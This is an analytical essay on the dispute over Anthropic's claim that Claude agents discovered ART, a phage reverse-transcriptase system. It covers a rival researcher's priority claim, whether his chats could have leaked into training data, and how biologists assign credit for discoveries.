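There is decent evidence that the finding had not already been published. The agent that found the array searched the literature before filing its report, and Zhang read the paper before its release. He had led the work on TIGR and published on bacterial reverse transcriptases, so he was unusually likely to recognise an earlier description. The best evidence is that Mestre, who knows the literature on these enzymes and has an obvious reason to cite an earlier paper if there is one, relies on unpublished drafts instead.

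An overlooked paper could still disprove part of Anthropic's claim. Biologists publishing the genome of a new phage may mention a set of repeats in a sentence or a supplementary table without connecting them to a reverse transcriptase, and a search for the enzyme would miss that. Such a paper would show that someone had already seen one of the arrays, but not that anyone had recognised ART as a system.

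Anthropic's reply does not contradict Mestre. If his group recorded the repeats in a thesis draft in the summer of 2025 and showed it only to colleagues, Anthropic's scientists could have read every relevant paper in 2026 and truthfully reported that none described ART.

Mestre's account conflicts with Anthropic's post of 23 September, which said that Claude "appears to be the first to notice" the array and the accessory protein, without limiting the claim to published work. If Mestre's drafts contain what he says they do, the claim is wrong, because people in Copenhagen had noticed the array earlier. Since Anthropic wrote "appears", the mistake was an honest one if nobody at the company knew of his work. Anthropic could correct the sentence by adding "in any published work".

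### How scientists settle priority

The rule that priority goes to whoever publishes first can be hard on someone who spent years on careful work. But other scientists can't test or build on a result they have never seen, and it is difficult to establish what somebody knew in private. The rule also gives people a reason to share what they find.

In biology, a preprint generally counts as publication for establishing priority. A doctoral thesis counts only once the university releases it. By this standard, Anthropic has priority for describing ART, dating from 23 September 2026, unless an earlier publication turns up.

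Anthropic first released the preprint on its own website, which is a weaker record than a public server because a company can change its own pages. This matters little here because news outlets described the main findings the same day, providing plenty of outside evidence for the date. The copy posted on bioRxiv in October makes it easier to check what the paper contained by then.

Unpublished work sometimes earns a share of the credit, and the best-known case is natural selection. Charles Darwin had worked on the idea for about twenty years without publishing it when Alfred Russel Wallace sent him an essay in 1858 with much the same theory. Darwin's friends arranged for the Linnean Society in London to hear Wallace's essay together with extracts from Darwin's unpublished 1844 essay and his 1857 letter to the American botanist Asa Gray. Darwin's claim was convincing because others could confirm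 it. The botanist Joseph Hooker had read the 1844 essay years before, and Gray had received the letter.

Mestre is in a weaker position than Darwin, who could announce his theory jointly with Wallace because Wallace's essay had not yet appeared in print. Anthropic had already published when Mestre came forward, so a joint first announcement was no longer possible. He can still publish his own account and ask others to recognise him as an independent discoverer. Some journals make this easier. *PLOS Biology*, for example, considers papers that confirm or extend a competitor's recent result if they arrive within six months.

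Patents have their own rules, which could matter if ART ever becomes a useful tool. The United States used to favour whoever invented something first, so dated laboratory notebooks could decide a case. Since 2013 it has generally favoured the first inventor to file an application. An old thesis draft would therefore help Mestre much more in a dispute over scientific credit than in one over a new American patent.

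### What dated drafts could prove

Mestre's drafts could show that his group saw ART first, depending on what they contain. A list of reverse transcriptases from jumbo phages would show only that he knew of the enzymes, and Anthropic already accepts that earlier scientists had identified them. A diagram with the repeats marked beside one of those enzymes would be strong evidence that he had noticed the array. To show that he had found the system, a draft would need to describe the enzyme, the repeats and the partner gene as occurring together in several phages and probably working together.

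The drafts would also need reliable dates. The date on a computer file is weak evidence because anyone can change it. A version stored on a university server is better, and so is an email to a supervisor with the chapter attached, since a second person then has a copy. Slides from a talk would be better still if people in the audience remember them. The same kind of evidence would show whether the group understood the repeats at the time or only recognised their importance after reading Anthropic's paper. Even an honest person can misremember this, because an odd feature in an old figure looks more significant once somebody else has explained it.

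Outsiders cannot make the comparison yet. Anthropic's preprint is public, but Recul noted in mid-October that Mestre's evidence was still his own unpublished work. Mestre can read both, so he is better informed than outside commentators, but he also has the most to gain from finding that they match. The other biologists CNN interviewed could comment on Anthropic's evidence but could not check Mestre's.

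Mestre could give a few independent biologists the dated pages of his thesis, without releasing the rest, and a list of the phages in which he had found the repeats, with the position of each array in the genome. They could check these against the arrays in Anthropic's preprint. If the same arrays appear in both, with the same enzyme beside them, the findings match. If the lists barely overlap, Mestre may have found a related system or other members of the same family.

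A match would show that the Copenhagen group noticed ART before Claude did. Anthropic would then have to withdraw its suggestion that Claude was first, though it would still have been the first to publish.

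## Checking whether Claude had learned it from a user's conversations

Even if the Copenhagen group saw the array first, a Claude agent could have found it independently. Mestre was not sure that it had. He had used Claude for years in the same research, and he worried that Anthropic had trained later models on what he typed. In that case the agent might have picked out ART because the model's training data already included a description of it, a problem called training-data leakage.

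### What Mestre shared with Claude

Mestre's team had used Anthropic's models regularly for three years, according to Anadolu Ajansı's report of 28 September. Bot Mutiny reports that the team used them to write code and draft manuscripts. Recul adds that Mestre's private Claude account held thesis drafts and his unpublished work on the enzymes. In Anadolu Ajansı's interview of 16 October, *Claude'un "keşfettiği" buluş üzerinde yıllardır çalışan biyolog, "otonom keşif" tanımına şüpheyle yaklaşıyor*, Mestre said that extensions also let Claude read parts of his working environment, including Slack messages and the Google Drive that held the group's projects.

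So plenty of material could have leaked, but it is much less clear what the chats contained about the repeats, and when. A model would have learned nothing about ART from three years of help with code if the repeats never came up.

The resemblance between ART and Mestre's work is weak evidence of leakage. Mestre told Anadolu Ajansı that both concern the same genes in the same viruses, but he also said that most of his genomic data came from public databases. Anyone who looked at the right stretch of those genomes would find the same enzyme beside the same repeats, with or without his help. A match in something the DNA does not determine, such as a mistake or an odd choice of which genes to leave out, would be stronger evidence because independent work would be unlikely to repeat it.

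*Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* reports that a mathematician complained in September that OpenAI's models had used his work without credit. He is better placed to make this kind of comparison. There are usually many ways to prove a theorem, so an unusual step that appears in two proofs suggests borrowing.

### How Mestre's position developed

Mestre first raised the suspicion in the New York Times article of 27 September, saying he was concerned that "this information was used to train future versions of the models". His main question was whether Claude had reached the result by its own reasoning or had been partly steered by his group's work. Anthropic denied in the same article that it had used the information for training. Mestre said he was stopping all use of Claude anyway.

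In October he told CNN that he was not claiming Anthropic had deliberately taken his work, and that he could not show it had. According to Recul's summary of Hunt's story, he found it more plausible that the search relied on considerably more prior scientific knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" implies. If so, Anthropic overstated Claude's independence but did not necessarily use his data.

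Eight days after the CNN story, he told Anadolu Ajansı that he still thought his group's work might have steered Claude, though he could not say whether it had. He also doubted the word "autonomous" for reasons unrelated to his chats. The scientists had set a narrow biological problem, he said, and experts had computed the dataset beforehand. Even if Claude had reached the result entirely without his work, he would call it AI-assisted science.

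Some coverage went further than Mestre did. Anadolu's article raised the question of "theft" and Sabah's headline included the word "stolen", but neither word appears in his quoted remarks.

### How his work could have reached the result

The numbers that determine how Claude responds do not change during a conversation, only when Anthropic trains the model again. A copy of Claude working for one customer also cannot look up another customer's chats. Claude's access to Mestre's Google Drive therefore did not directly give the ART agents any information. For them to have learned from his chats, Anthropic would have had to store the chats and include them in the training data for Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the search, and the model would have had to retain the relevant detail.

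That last step is hard to judge. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2022) found that a model is more likely to reproduce a passage that occurs many times in its training data, and that larger models memorise more. One researcher's drafts would be a tiny share of the data, although he may have pasted the same paragraphs repeatedly while revising them. But the model would not need to remember them word for word, because a weak association between these enzymes and repeats might be enough to make an agent look at the neighbouring DNA.

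An Anthropic employee could have read the user's chats, recognised what was in them and told the people who wrote the research brief. This would have been a serious breach of confidence, and Anthropic's access logs should record whether anyone opened the chats. The published descriptions of the brief don't mention repeats, so a tip would probably have affected only the choice of enzyme family, which Anthropic had ordinary reasons to make anyway.

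Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes and the University of California, San Francisco, told the New York Times that "many of us know about these systems." It is unclear from this remark whether he meant the whole system or only the enzymes. Biologists often hear about unpublished work from colleagues or at conferences, and Anthropic's scientists could have heard about this work that way. If someone had put slides or an abstract online, Claude could have encountered them in ordinary web data.

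Published work on related systems could also have helped. According to Bot Mutiny, which cites TechCrunch, Amodei said that Stanford researchers had already found something "in some ways similar" to ART. A model that had learned about the Stanford system would have had more reason to notice ART, as would a biologist who had read about it. Using the literature this way is normal and calls for a citation.

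The scientists' own expertise is the explanation closest to the one Mestre prefers. It requires only that the people who designed the search knew the field, which they did, and their knowledge informed the choice of enzyme family. Their expertise would explain more of the result if the full brief or the harness also directed agents towards jumbo phages or the DNA around the enzymes.

### What Anthropic denied

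Anthropic said in its statement to the New York Times that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that the company's molecular biology team cannot see them.

Because it says "any," the denial about training covers every user, including Mestre, but Anthropic did not say that it had checked his account. The denial about access covers only the "molecular biology team." Anthropic has described the people who train Claude in biology and the people who run the experiments as a single team, so it would help to know whether that term includes the trainers, who are the most likely to handle training data.

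### What Anthropic's data terms allowed

Until the autumn of 2025, Anthropic did not by default train its models on chats from consumer accounts. The main exceptions were chats users had submitted as feedback and chats its safety systems had flagged. On 28 August 2025, in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, Anthropic announced that it would train on chats from its Free, Pro and Max plans if users allowed it. It first gave existing users until 28 September to choose, then extended the deadline to 8 October.

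The permission was switched on by default in the notice, so a user who clicked "Accept" without changing the switch gave permission. It applied to new chats and to old ones that the user resumed, and Anthropic could keep these chats for five years instead of 30 days. Users could withdraw permission later, but this did not remove their chats from models that Anthropic had already trained.

The change did not apply to commercial customers, including companies and universities with their own contracts. Anthropic does not train on their chats by default. Recul calls Mestre's account "private", which suggests, but does not establish, that it was a personal subscription under the consumer terms.

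Anthropic's privacy guidance excluded the raw content of connected services such as Google Drive from training, unless the user copied it into a chat. Most of the content in Mestre's Drive folders would therefore have been excluded even if he had left the permission on. But if Claude had quoted a passage from one of his drafts in an answer, the passage would presumably have become part of the chat.

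Mestre's case is harder to settle because his chats about the repeats could have begun before the new terms took effect. He says his group knew about the repeats more than a year before late September 2026. Those early chats would have become available for training if he allowed it and then reopened them, and people often reopen a chat while writing something as long as a dissertation.

The new terms also make Anthropic's denial surprising. The company had asked millions of people for permission to train on their chats, and its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), which describes the model and its testing, lists data from users who opted in among the training data. Yet Anthropic told the New York Times that Claude had not been trained on any user transcripts. Both statements can be true if Anthropic left such data out of Mythos 5's training, or if by "transcripts" it meant chats before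 identifying details are removed. The second reading would leave Mestre's question open. Anthropic could answer it by saying whether it trained Mythos 5 on any consumer chats, in any form.

Mestre told Anadolu Ajansı that AI companies should get explicit consent instead of relying on unclear defaults, and should keep what a model reads while answering a question separate from its training data. He also wants researchers to be able to audit which connected services an agent can reach. For sensitive work, he expects scientists to rely more on private systems and on open models that their institutions run.

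### Checks that could settle the question

| Check | Who could do it | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account type and training setting | Mestre or Anthropic | Whether the terms allowed training on his chats | Whether Anthropic did train on them |
| Dates of his chats about the repeats | Mestre, with training dates from Anthropic | That the model could not have learned from them, if they all came too late | Whether earlier chats had any effect |
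| Session transcripts | Anthropic | What led the agent to the DNA, and what its literature search found | What the model had learned but did not write down |
| Questions about ART without the DNA | Anyone with access to Mythos 5 | Whether the model can describe ART from memory | Where it got the description |
| Search of training data and access logs | An outside auditor | Whether his text was in the data and whether staff opened his chats | Reworded versions of his text |

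Mestre could begin by checking his account settings, which would take a few minutes. If he had a commercial account, or had always refused permission for training, Anthropic could have trained on his chats only under one of the exceptions or by breaking its terms.

AI developers usually give a cutoff date for a model's training data, but they may add newer material in the later stages of training. The relevant date is therefore the last one on which user data could have entered Mythos 5's training. If Mestre first mentioned the repeats to Claude after that date, the model cannot have learned about them from him.

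The most useful part of the session transcripts would be what came just before the agent saw the array. An agent that went straight to this piece of DNA without giving a reason would look suspicious. In Constantin's account, the agent stopped to look at the DNA around an odd enzyme, which is an ordinary reason to be there. But a model can use something it has learned without mentioning it, so even a complete transcript could not rule out leakage.

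Testers could also ask Mythos 5 what lies beside the reverse transcriptases of jumbo phages, without giving it DNA sequences or web access. If it correctly described the partner gene and repeats about 200 letters long, that would be hard to explain as a guess. They should ask the same question about invented systems, in case the model tends to answer "repeats" for any enzyme.

Bot Mutiny reports that Mestre's group nicknamed the enzymes "jumbotrons", which is a better clue because nobody could work that name out from a genome. Anthropic had trained Mythos 5 before the nickname appeared in the press. If the model connects the word with phage enzymes, it most likely learned this from the group's own material or from someone who had heard about it. If it doesn't, that is only weak evidence against leakage, because a model may have learned something that a particular question doesn't bring out.

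Anthropic could also test whether Claude needed a leak by giving the same stretch of DNA to an older model whose training ended before Mestre's group noticed the repeats. If the older model also flagged the array, it would have done so without his work. If it missed the array, that would prove little, because older models are generally less capable.

The internal signals for repeated DNA that Yoon and colleagues found in Mythos 5 cannot show whether the model had learned from Mestre's drafts. A model trained on the drafts could have the same signals, and they would respond to the same array. The drafts would instead have affected the agent's decision to look beside this enzyme or its judgement that the repeats were worth reporting.

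An outside audit could be the most thorough check. The auditor would search the training data for "jumbotrons" and for distinctive sentences from Mestre's chats, and would check whether anyone at Anthropic had opened the chats. A clean result would be good evidence against both training and staff access, provided that Anthropic handed over all the data and logs. An exact search could still miss text that the company had reworded before training. Mestre would have to supply the chats, and given the dispute, he may prefer to give them to someone outside Anthropic.

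## Deciding whether an unexplained DNA pattern is a discovery

Even if Claude had no help from a user's chats, biologists would still disagree about whether ART is a discovery, because nobody knows what it does. They disagree partly about how much Anthropic's evidence shows and partly about what "discovery" should mean.

### Evidence that phages copy the array into RNA

A row of repeats, such as ART's 3 to 21 units of about 200 letters each, can be a useless leftover, so it matters whether it is transcribed into RNA. Constantin distinguishes two pieces of evidence that ART's array is. In laboratory tests, Anthropic's scientists found that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In already public data on a *Staphylococcus* phage, these RNAs made up as much as 8% of the viral RNA 15 minutes into infection.

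Recul describes the two as a single laboratory experiment with a *Staphylococcus* phage. If Constantin's more detailed version is right, the most striking number in the preprint comes from someone else's experiment. This is partly a strength, because those researchers were not looking for ART and had no reason to favour it. But they may not have set out to measure short RNAs, and some standard ways of preparing RNA for sequencing lose molecules of this size. The 8% is a maximum and is best treated as a rough figure.

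That is still a lot of RNA for a stretch of DNA this short. The longest arrays run to about 4,200 letters, and a jumbo phage has at least 200,000, so an array takes up at most about 2% of the genome. It would account for the same share of the RNA if the phage copied all its DNA equally. The peak in the *Staphylococcus* data is about four times that, and the ratio would be higher for a shorter array or a larger genome. The RNA is therefore unlikely to be background noise, although this level of activity isn't unique to the array, since some ordinary phage genes are also very active.

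The RNAs also appear as separate units. The phage might cut them from one long RNA, as a cell does with CRISPR, or start a new RNA at each unit. Yoon and colleagues say the separate units suggest "an RT system directed by a repertoire of distinct RNAs", where RT stands for reverse transcriptase. The evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

Biologists have argued before about whether copying DNA into RNA shows that the DNA has a function. In 2012 the ENCODE project, a large survey of human DNA, reported that about 80% of the human genome had some biochemical function. Critics replied that cells copy plenty of DNA into RNA for no purpose. The same caution applies to ART, though less strongly, because phage genomes are compact and a phage that carried useless DNA and used energy to copy it would tend to lose out to one that didn't. The array probably does something for the phage, but the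 RNA gives little indication of what.

### What nobody has shown about ART

| Claim | Evidence so far | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The array produces short RNAs | Anthropic's laboratory tests and the *Staphylococcus* data | Repeat the measurement in other phages |
| The enzyme makes DNA | Its resemblance to other reverse transcriptases | Purify it, supply RNA and the building blocks of DNA, and look for new DNA |
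| The enzyme uses the array's RNAs | The array lies beside its gene | Pull the enzyme out of infected cells and identify any RNA attached to it |
| The partner protein works with the enzyme | Their genes are neighbours | Remove the partner gene and see what changes |
| ART helps the phage | The phage makes a lot of the RNA | Delete ART and compare how well the phage grows |
| ART can edit genes | None | Test whether it changes a chosen stretch of DNA |

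According to Constantin, the preprint acknowledges the gaps in the second and third rows. The second is easy to overlook because everyone calls ART an enzyme system, and an enzyme by definition drives a chemical reaction. Biologists identified this one from its sequence, which is usually a good guide, but a protein can keep an enzyme's shape after losing its activity. For example, part of Prp8, a protein that human cells use to edit their RNA, is descended from a reverse transcriptase but no longer copies anything.

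Even a working enzyme might not use the array. An enzyme that did use the array's RNAs to make DNA would still be far from gene editing, which means changing a cell's DNA at a place the user chooses. In nature, retrons make DNA from their own RNA but do not edit anything. 张 reports that the researchers think ART is worth investigating as an RNA-guided enzyme system, but that this does not show that it can edit genes.

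*Protein-primed homopolymer synthesis by an antiviral reverse transcriptase*, by Tang, Žedaveinytė and Burman, describes DRT9, a relative of ART in the DRT group of bacterial defence systems. The team froze the enzyme, imaged it with an electron microscope and found six-part complexes built around a noncoding RNA. That RNA holds the complex together and is also the template from which the enzyme makes DNA, which consists of the letter A repeated. Most enzymes that make DNA need a short starter strand to build on, but the experiments indicated that DRT9 probably starts from an amino acid of its own, so the new DNA is chemically joined to the protein. The team also found that phages carry triggers for the system and that bacteria carry silencers that hold it back.

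A biologist with only the DRT9 genes and a measurement of the RNA could have guessed that the enzyme copied the RNA into DNA, but would have been very unlikely to guess the rest.

Experiments revealed the string of As, the six-part complex and the odd starting point. Nobody could have worked them out from the gene sequences alone.

No one has publicly reported any of this work for ART yet. 张 reports that Anthropic listed three things to learn before anyone can say whether ART will become a tool: what the short RNAs target, what the partner protein does, and how the phage controls the system. The version of Anthropic's post last modified on 28 October still described ART's function as unknown.

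### Harrington's objection

Lucas Harrington, the biologist whose criticism went viral, co-founded the CRISPR company Mammoth Biosciences and earned his doctorate in the lab of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR gene editing. He argued on X that the discovery is working out what a gene cluster does, not finding the cluster. The endorsement from Eli Lilly's chief executive is weak evidence about the biology, although drug companies have long experience with promising leads that fail.

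In an analysis that MIT Technology Review Japan published in translation, James O'Donnell describes the usual route. A researcher searching a library of DNA might find a strange sequence that codes for an interesting enzyme. The researcher then has to learn what the enzyme does, and finally how to make it do something useful. Claude's agents found a pattern around a known enzyme, which puts ART near the beginning of that route.

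Recul quotes two scientists who spoke to CNN. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results preliminary and said they "don't demonstrate gene editing or provide a mechanistic picture of exactly what's happening". Gustavo Sudre thinks the agents' use of judgement is a real change, but also said that the gap between an interesting pattern and useful knowledge "is where most of the work lives".

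There is good evidence that many candidates fail in the later work. In 2018 Rotem Sorek's group at the Weizmann Institute in Israel searched microbial genomes for unknown defence systems, picked the most promising gene clusters and put them into living bacteria. Fewer than half of the tested clusters gave protection. Some of the others may work under conditions the group didn't try, but researchers can't assume that a cluster works just because it looks right on a computer.

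Harrington's standard doesn't fit retrons well, though, and they are among the closest relatives of ART. In 1984 a group that included Masayori and Sumiko Inouye reported a strange small DNA in a soil bacterium. By 1989 researchers had shown that a reverse transcriptase made it. Nobody showed what retrons were for until 2020, when experiments revealed that they defend bacteria against phages. It would be odd to say that nobody had discovered retrons before then, since researchers had already studied them for 36 years and used them to help edit genes in yeast.

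"What it does" can mean either the system's chemistry (which molecules go in and what comes out) or its purpose (how it helps the organism that carries it). Biologists knew much of the chemistry of retrons decades before they knew the purpose. If Harrington means that a discovery requires both, his standard is stricter than the one biologists have used in practice. If he means that it requires at least one, retrons met that standard by 1989, but ART hasn't met it yet.

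Feng Zhang was more favourable. He called the work an exciting example of AI agents contributing to biological discovery, and thought that RNA repeat arrays linked to reverse transcriptases deserve close study. Harrington could accept nearly all of that, because agents can contribute to a discovery that other people finish.

O'Donnell, too, counted narrowing the candidates as real scientific work. Laboratory time is expensive, and a good shortlist saves much of it. But one promising case can't show how good this shortlist was. Anthropic could find out by testing the candidates from ten of the agents' reports alongside ten reverse transcriptase clusters that a biologist had picked in an afternoon, without telling the people running the tests which were which. If the agents' choices were active more often, the selection would deserve some credit even if nothing came of ART itself.

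Bassi thought the important part was the AI's independence, which concerns AI rather than phages. If an experiment showed that ART does nothing, the biology would be much less interesting, but noticing the array would be just as much of an achievement for the agent.

Harrington also had a practical reason for being strict. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* reports that he suggested setting the bar high now, so that people will appreciate how big a deal it is when an AI does discover a fundamentally new biological mechanism. This concern is sensible, because if "discovery" covers every odd cluster, the word won't distinguish the clusters an agent has explained. A high bar would also protect AI companies from critics who raise it after each result, if someone writes it down beforehand. A fair standard might require that an AI propose what a system does, that the proposal rule out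 some experimental results, and that experiments then support it. Claude could still meet that standard with ART.

### CRISPR between 1987 and 2012

CRISPR, one of the opening examples in Anthropic's post, is a natural test of Harrington's view because different people took each step, years apart.

| Year | What researchers established | Who |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Odd repeats beside a gene in *E. coli* | Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues, Osaka |
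| 1993–2000 | Similar repeats in many different microbes | Francisco Mojica and colleagues, Alicante |
| 2002 | The cas genes beside the repeats | Ruud Jansen and colleagues, Utrecht |
| 2005 | Matches between the DNA in the arrays and phage DNA | Mojica's group and two groups in France |
| 2007 | Defence against phages | Rodolphe Barrangou, Philippe Horvath and colleagues |
| 2012 | Cutting of DNA at a site the researcher chooses | Emmanuelle Charpentier, Jennifer Doudna and colleagues; Virginijus Šikšnys's group separately |

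Ishino's team was studying a gene that affects the enzyme alkaline phosphatase when they found five nearly identical stretches of 29 DNA letters next to it, with 32 letters between one stretch and the next. They reported this at the end of their paper and added that "the biological significance of these sequences is not known".

As a doctoral student, Mojica found repeats of this kind in a salt-loving microbe. By 2000 he had found them in about twenty species and recognised them as one family. Jansen's group then identified the cas genes and published the name CRISPR. The real clue to their function came in 2005, when researchers noticed that the stretches between the repeats matched phage DNA. Barrangou and Horvath, of the food company Danisco, tested whether these stretches protected against phages, using a bacterium that makes yoghurt. When they added a stretch that matched a phage, the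 bacterium resisted that phage, and when they removed it, the resistance disappeared.

People credit several of these scientists with discoveries, but not the same one. Histories credit Ishino with finding the repeats and often credit Mojica with discovering CRISPR, although he wasn't the first to see the repeats and didn't carry out the decisive test of what they do. Barrangou and Horvath are credited with showing that CRISPR is an immune system. Charpentier and Doudna won the 2020 Nobel Prize in Chemistry "for the development of a method for genome editing", a citation that does not name anyone as the discoverer of CRISPR.

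Under Harrington's standard, the discovery came in 2007. That fits how many biologists talk about the immune system, but it doesn't count Mojica's work in the 1990s as a discovery, even though that work turned a curiosity into a question others could pursue. By then, Dutch researchers were already using the repeats to tell strains of tuberculosis apart, because the DNA between the repeats varies from strain to strain.

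The evidence for ART in September 2026 was roughly where the evidence for CRISPR had been in 2002. By then, biologists had seen the CRISPR repeats in many genomes, linked them to neighbouring genes, and detected short RNAs from them in one microbe. They first demonstrated the function five years later and programmable cutting ten years later. The agents and Anthropic's scientists reached this stage with ART much faster, partly because they had CRISPR as a guide to what an array might mean.

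The comparison also gives a reason to distrust early guesses. In 1995 Mojica's group proposed that the repeats helped a cell divide its DNA between its offspring. In 2002 another group inferred that the cas genes belonged to a DNA repair system. Both groups were capable and reasoned from the evidence they had, but neither had identified the main function. Yoon and colleagues' suggestion that RNAs from the array direct ART's enzyme is a similar inference.

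People know CRISPR's history because it changed biology, and nobody writes histories of the DNA repeats that turned out to be unimportant. So the fact that CRISPR began as an unexplained pattern tells us very little about the chance that any other unexplained pattern will become important.

### Kuhn's account of discovery

The CRISPR story looks untidy only if one expects a discovery to have a single date and discoverer. In 1962, the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* and in an article for *Science* that this expectation is often a mistake. A sentence like "oxygen was discovered" makes discovery sound like a single act, similar to seeing or touching. Kuhn thought that finding a new kind of thing involves "recognizing both that something is and what it is", and different people can take these two steps years apart.

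Oxygen was his main example, and at least three people have a claim to discovering it. The Swedish apothecary Carl Scheele probably made the gas first but did not publish until 1777, after others had announced it. Joseph Priestley collected it in England in 1774 and mistook it for nitrous oxide. The next year he decided it was ordinary air with less than the usual amount of phlogiston, a substance chemists then believed burning things released. Antoine Lavoisier, in Paris, first took it for pure air but by 1777 had concluded it was a distinct gas and one of the main components of the atmosphere.

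Each claim has a problem. Kuhn pointed out that if having oxygen in a bottle is enough, then everyone who ever bottled air discovered it. Priestley had a fairly pure sample but never accepted what it was. Lavoisier came much closer, but he went on wrongly believing that oxygen contained a "principle of acidity". If a discoverer has to understand a thing completely, Lavoisier didn't discover oxygen either. Kuhn concluded that the discovery took place over years, and that there is no good answer to exactly when it happened or which one person was responsible.

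For ART, the researchers who deposited the phage genomes are like the people who bottled air. They had the array in their data but, as far as the published record shows, did not remark on it. The agent recognised that something was there and began to identify it by comparing the array with known systems and concluding that it belonged to none of them. Ruling out known systems is a fairly small part of establishing what the array is. On Kuhn's account, then, the discovery of ART is still under way, and whoever works out the function will share in it. If Mestre's group saw the repeats earlier, that would only add another participant.

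Kuhn's account does not fit ART perfectly. He was mainly concerned with things that existing theory had no place for, such as oxygen, which chemists could not make sense of until they changed their ideas about burning. He treated discoveries that theory had predicted differently. When new elements filled gaps in the periodic table, for example, scientists knew what they were looking for and could recognise it at once. ART seems to fall between the two. Nobody predicted it, but biologists already have the ideas of a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene and an array, and may not need new ones.

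Another of Kuhn's examples favours Anthropic more. Between 1690 and 1781, astronomers recorded a star at least 17 times in places where Uranus must have been. In 1781 William Herschel looked at it with a better telescope, saw that it was not an ordinary star, and announced a comet. Over the following months, other astronomers worked out that it was a planet. Herschel still gets the credit, although he was wrong about what he had found. He noticed something odd about an object that others had recorded as a star, and the agent did much the same with the phage DNA.

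A person can win lasting credit for noticing something before anyone knows what it is, as happened with Uranus. But astronomers worked out what Uranus was within a couple of years, so hardly anyone had to argue over credit while it was still unexplained. If biologists explain ART soon and it proves important, people will probably look back on September 2026 as the discovery. Few will care who noticed it if it turns out to be trivial or stays unexplained for twenty years. The question can't be fully settled now, because part of the answer depends on experiments that nobody has done.

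### Instrument or discoverer

O'Donnell complained that AI companies present their systems as discoverers rather than instruments. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* reports that some scientists find this incompatible with how their field works, because new knowledge more often comes from people collaborating with a growing set of tools.

Nobody credits a microscope with a discovery, because it shows whatever is under the lens and the person looking has to decide which specks matter. Software can do some of that selection without earning credit either. In September 2015 a computer program flagged the first detected gravitational wave, a ripple in space from two colliding black holes, within minutes of its arrival. The credit went to physicists because they had decided in advance what would count as interesting and built the program to flag signals of that general kind.

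Comparing Claude to a microscope suits much of the ART search, such as collecting reverse transcriptases and scoring their neighbours, which an ordinary program could also do. The comparison works less well for the agent's decision to stop at a piece of DNA because it looked strange.

The discovery of pulsars is a closer match for that moment. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, was checking paper charts from a new radio telescope that her supervisor, Antony Hewish, had designed to study distant galaxies. She noticed some "scruff" that looked like neither a galaxy nor interference. She kept investigating, and it proved to be a regular pulse from the sky. Neither she nor Hewish knew what produced it. In 1968 other physicists explained it as a spinning neutron star, the collapsed core of a dead star.

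The telescope and its pen recorded the pulse, but Bell Burnell noticed it, and most people now call her the discoverer. The Nobel committee gave the 1974 prize to Hewish and another astronomer, Martin Ryle, which many scientists still consider unfair to her. If she deserves credit for noticing an anomaly that the survey was not designed to find, it is hard to deny an agent any credit for the same step, since its part was closer to hers than to the recording equipment's.

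Bell Burnell's case differs from the agent's in important ways. She had helped to build the telescope, and she spent weeks ruling out other explanations. She also found a second pulsar, which made it much harder to dismiss the first as a fault or a one-off. The agent did its checking within a single day, and people at Anthropic carried out the experiments. Bell Burnell could also defend the finding to other astronomers, and would have faced the embarrassment if it had turned out to be a wiring fault, whereas someone else has to answer for an agent's claim after its session ends.

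An instrument should earn a discoverer's credit for a step only if it picks out something its users had not told it to look for and gives reasons for its importance that hold up when others check them. The agent seems to have met the first condition, if the brief was as general as Anthropic describes. It has made a respectable start on the second, since the array does produce RNA, but its reasons for thinking ART might be an important system remain untested.

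Assigning credit doesn't require deciding whether Claude understands biology the way a person does. People use credit to explain how a finding came about, and for that purpose it is accurate to say that an agent noticed the array. They also use it to reward people and hold them responsible, and it is unclear what rewarding Claude would mean. In practice, calling Claude a discoverer benefits Anthropic, the company that sells it. Microscope makers don't usually credit their microscopes with their customers' findings, but here Anthropic was both the maker and the user.

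If a university group had bought access to Claude, given it the same brief and got the same report, the agent would have done the same work, but the group would probably have announced that its biologists had found ART with the help of AI. Anthropic might then have complained that this gave the model too little credit.

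## Writing down the credit: author lists, announcements and headlines

In September, Anthropic credited the discovery to AI agents in the title of its preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, but listed six people as the authors. Biologists who build on ART will cite Yoon and colleagues, so they will get the credit in the scientific literature, but most newspaper readers heard that Claude made the discovery.

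### Six people under a title about agents

The first author on a biology paper has usually done most of the work, and the last authors have usually led it. Peter Yoon is listed first here. Nicholas Perry and Matthew Durrant are listed last and are the corresponding authors. In between are Januka Athukoralage, Emmanuel Ameisen and Eric Kauderer-Abrams. Ameisen has published research on how language models work internally, which suggests he contributed to the study of Mythos 5's signals for repeated DNA. Kauderer-Abrams runs Anthropic's life sciences work. The other four authors are presumably the senior molecular biologists whom Ilya Finkelstein counted.

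The abstract is more careful than the title. It says that "we deployed" copies of Claude Code and that "Claude identified the ART family", which distinguishes what the people did from what the agents did. It concludes that language models can "initiate biological discoveries", a weaker claim than saying they can make them.

The title could have been more modest. In 2020, MIT researchers used a neural network to pick out halicin, a compound that kills many kinds of bacteria. Their paper's title, "A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery", presents the AI as a method and implies that the researchers made the discovery.

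Yoon and colleagues could have changed their title when they sent the preprint to bioRxiv. Its bioRxiv number contains the date 5 October, eight days after the New York Times published Mestre's complaint, so they had probably seen the criticism. Recul linked to the bioRxiv version five days after it went up and mentioned no change to the title or the authors. But Recul wasn't comparing the two versions, and a new sentence about who contributed what would be easy to miss.

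### Why journals don't accept AI authors

Many medical and biology journals follow the rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). An author has to meet all four of its conditions:

- contribute substantially to the design of the work, or to the data and their analysis
- help to draft the paper or revise it critically
- approve the final version
- agree to answer for the work if anyone questions its accuracy or integrity.

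The agent that found the array clearly contributed to the analysis, and it may have helped with the drafting if the scientists reused text from its report. But its session ended long before there was a final version to approve, and it can't answer letters about the paper. In 2023 the committee added a rule that chatbots should not be authors, because they cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work.

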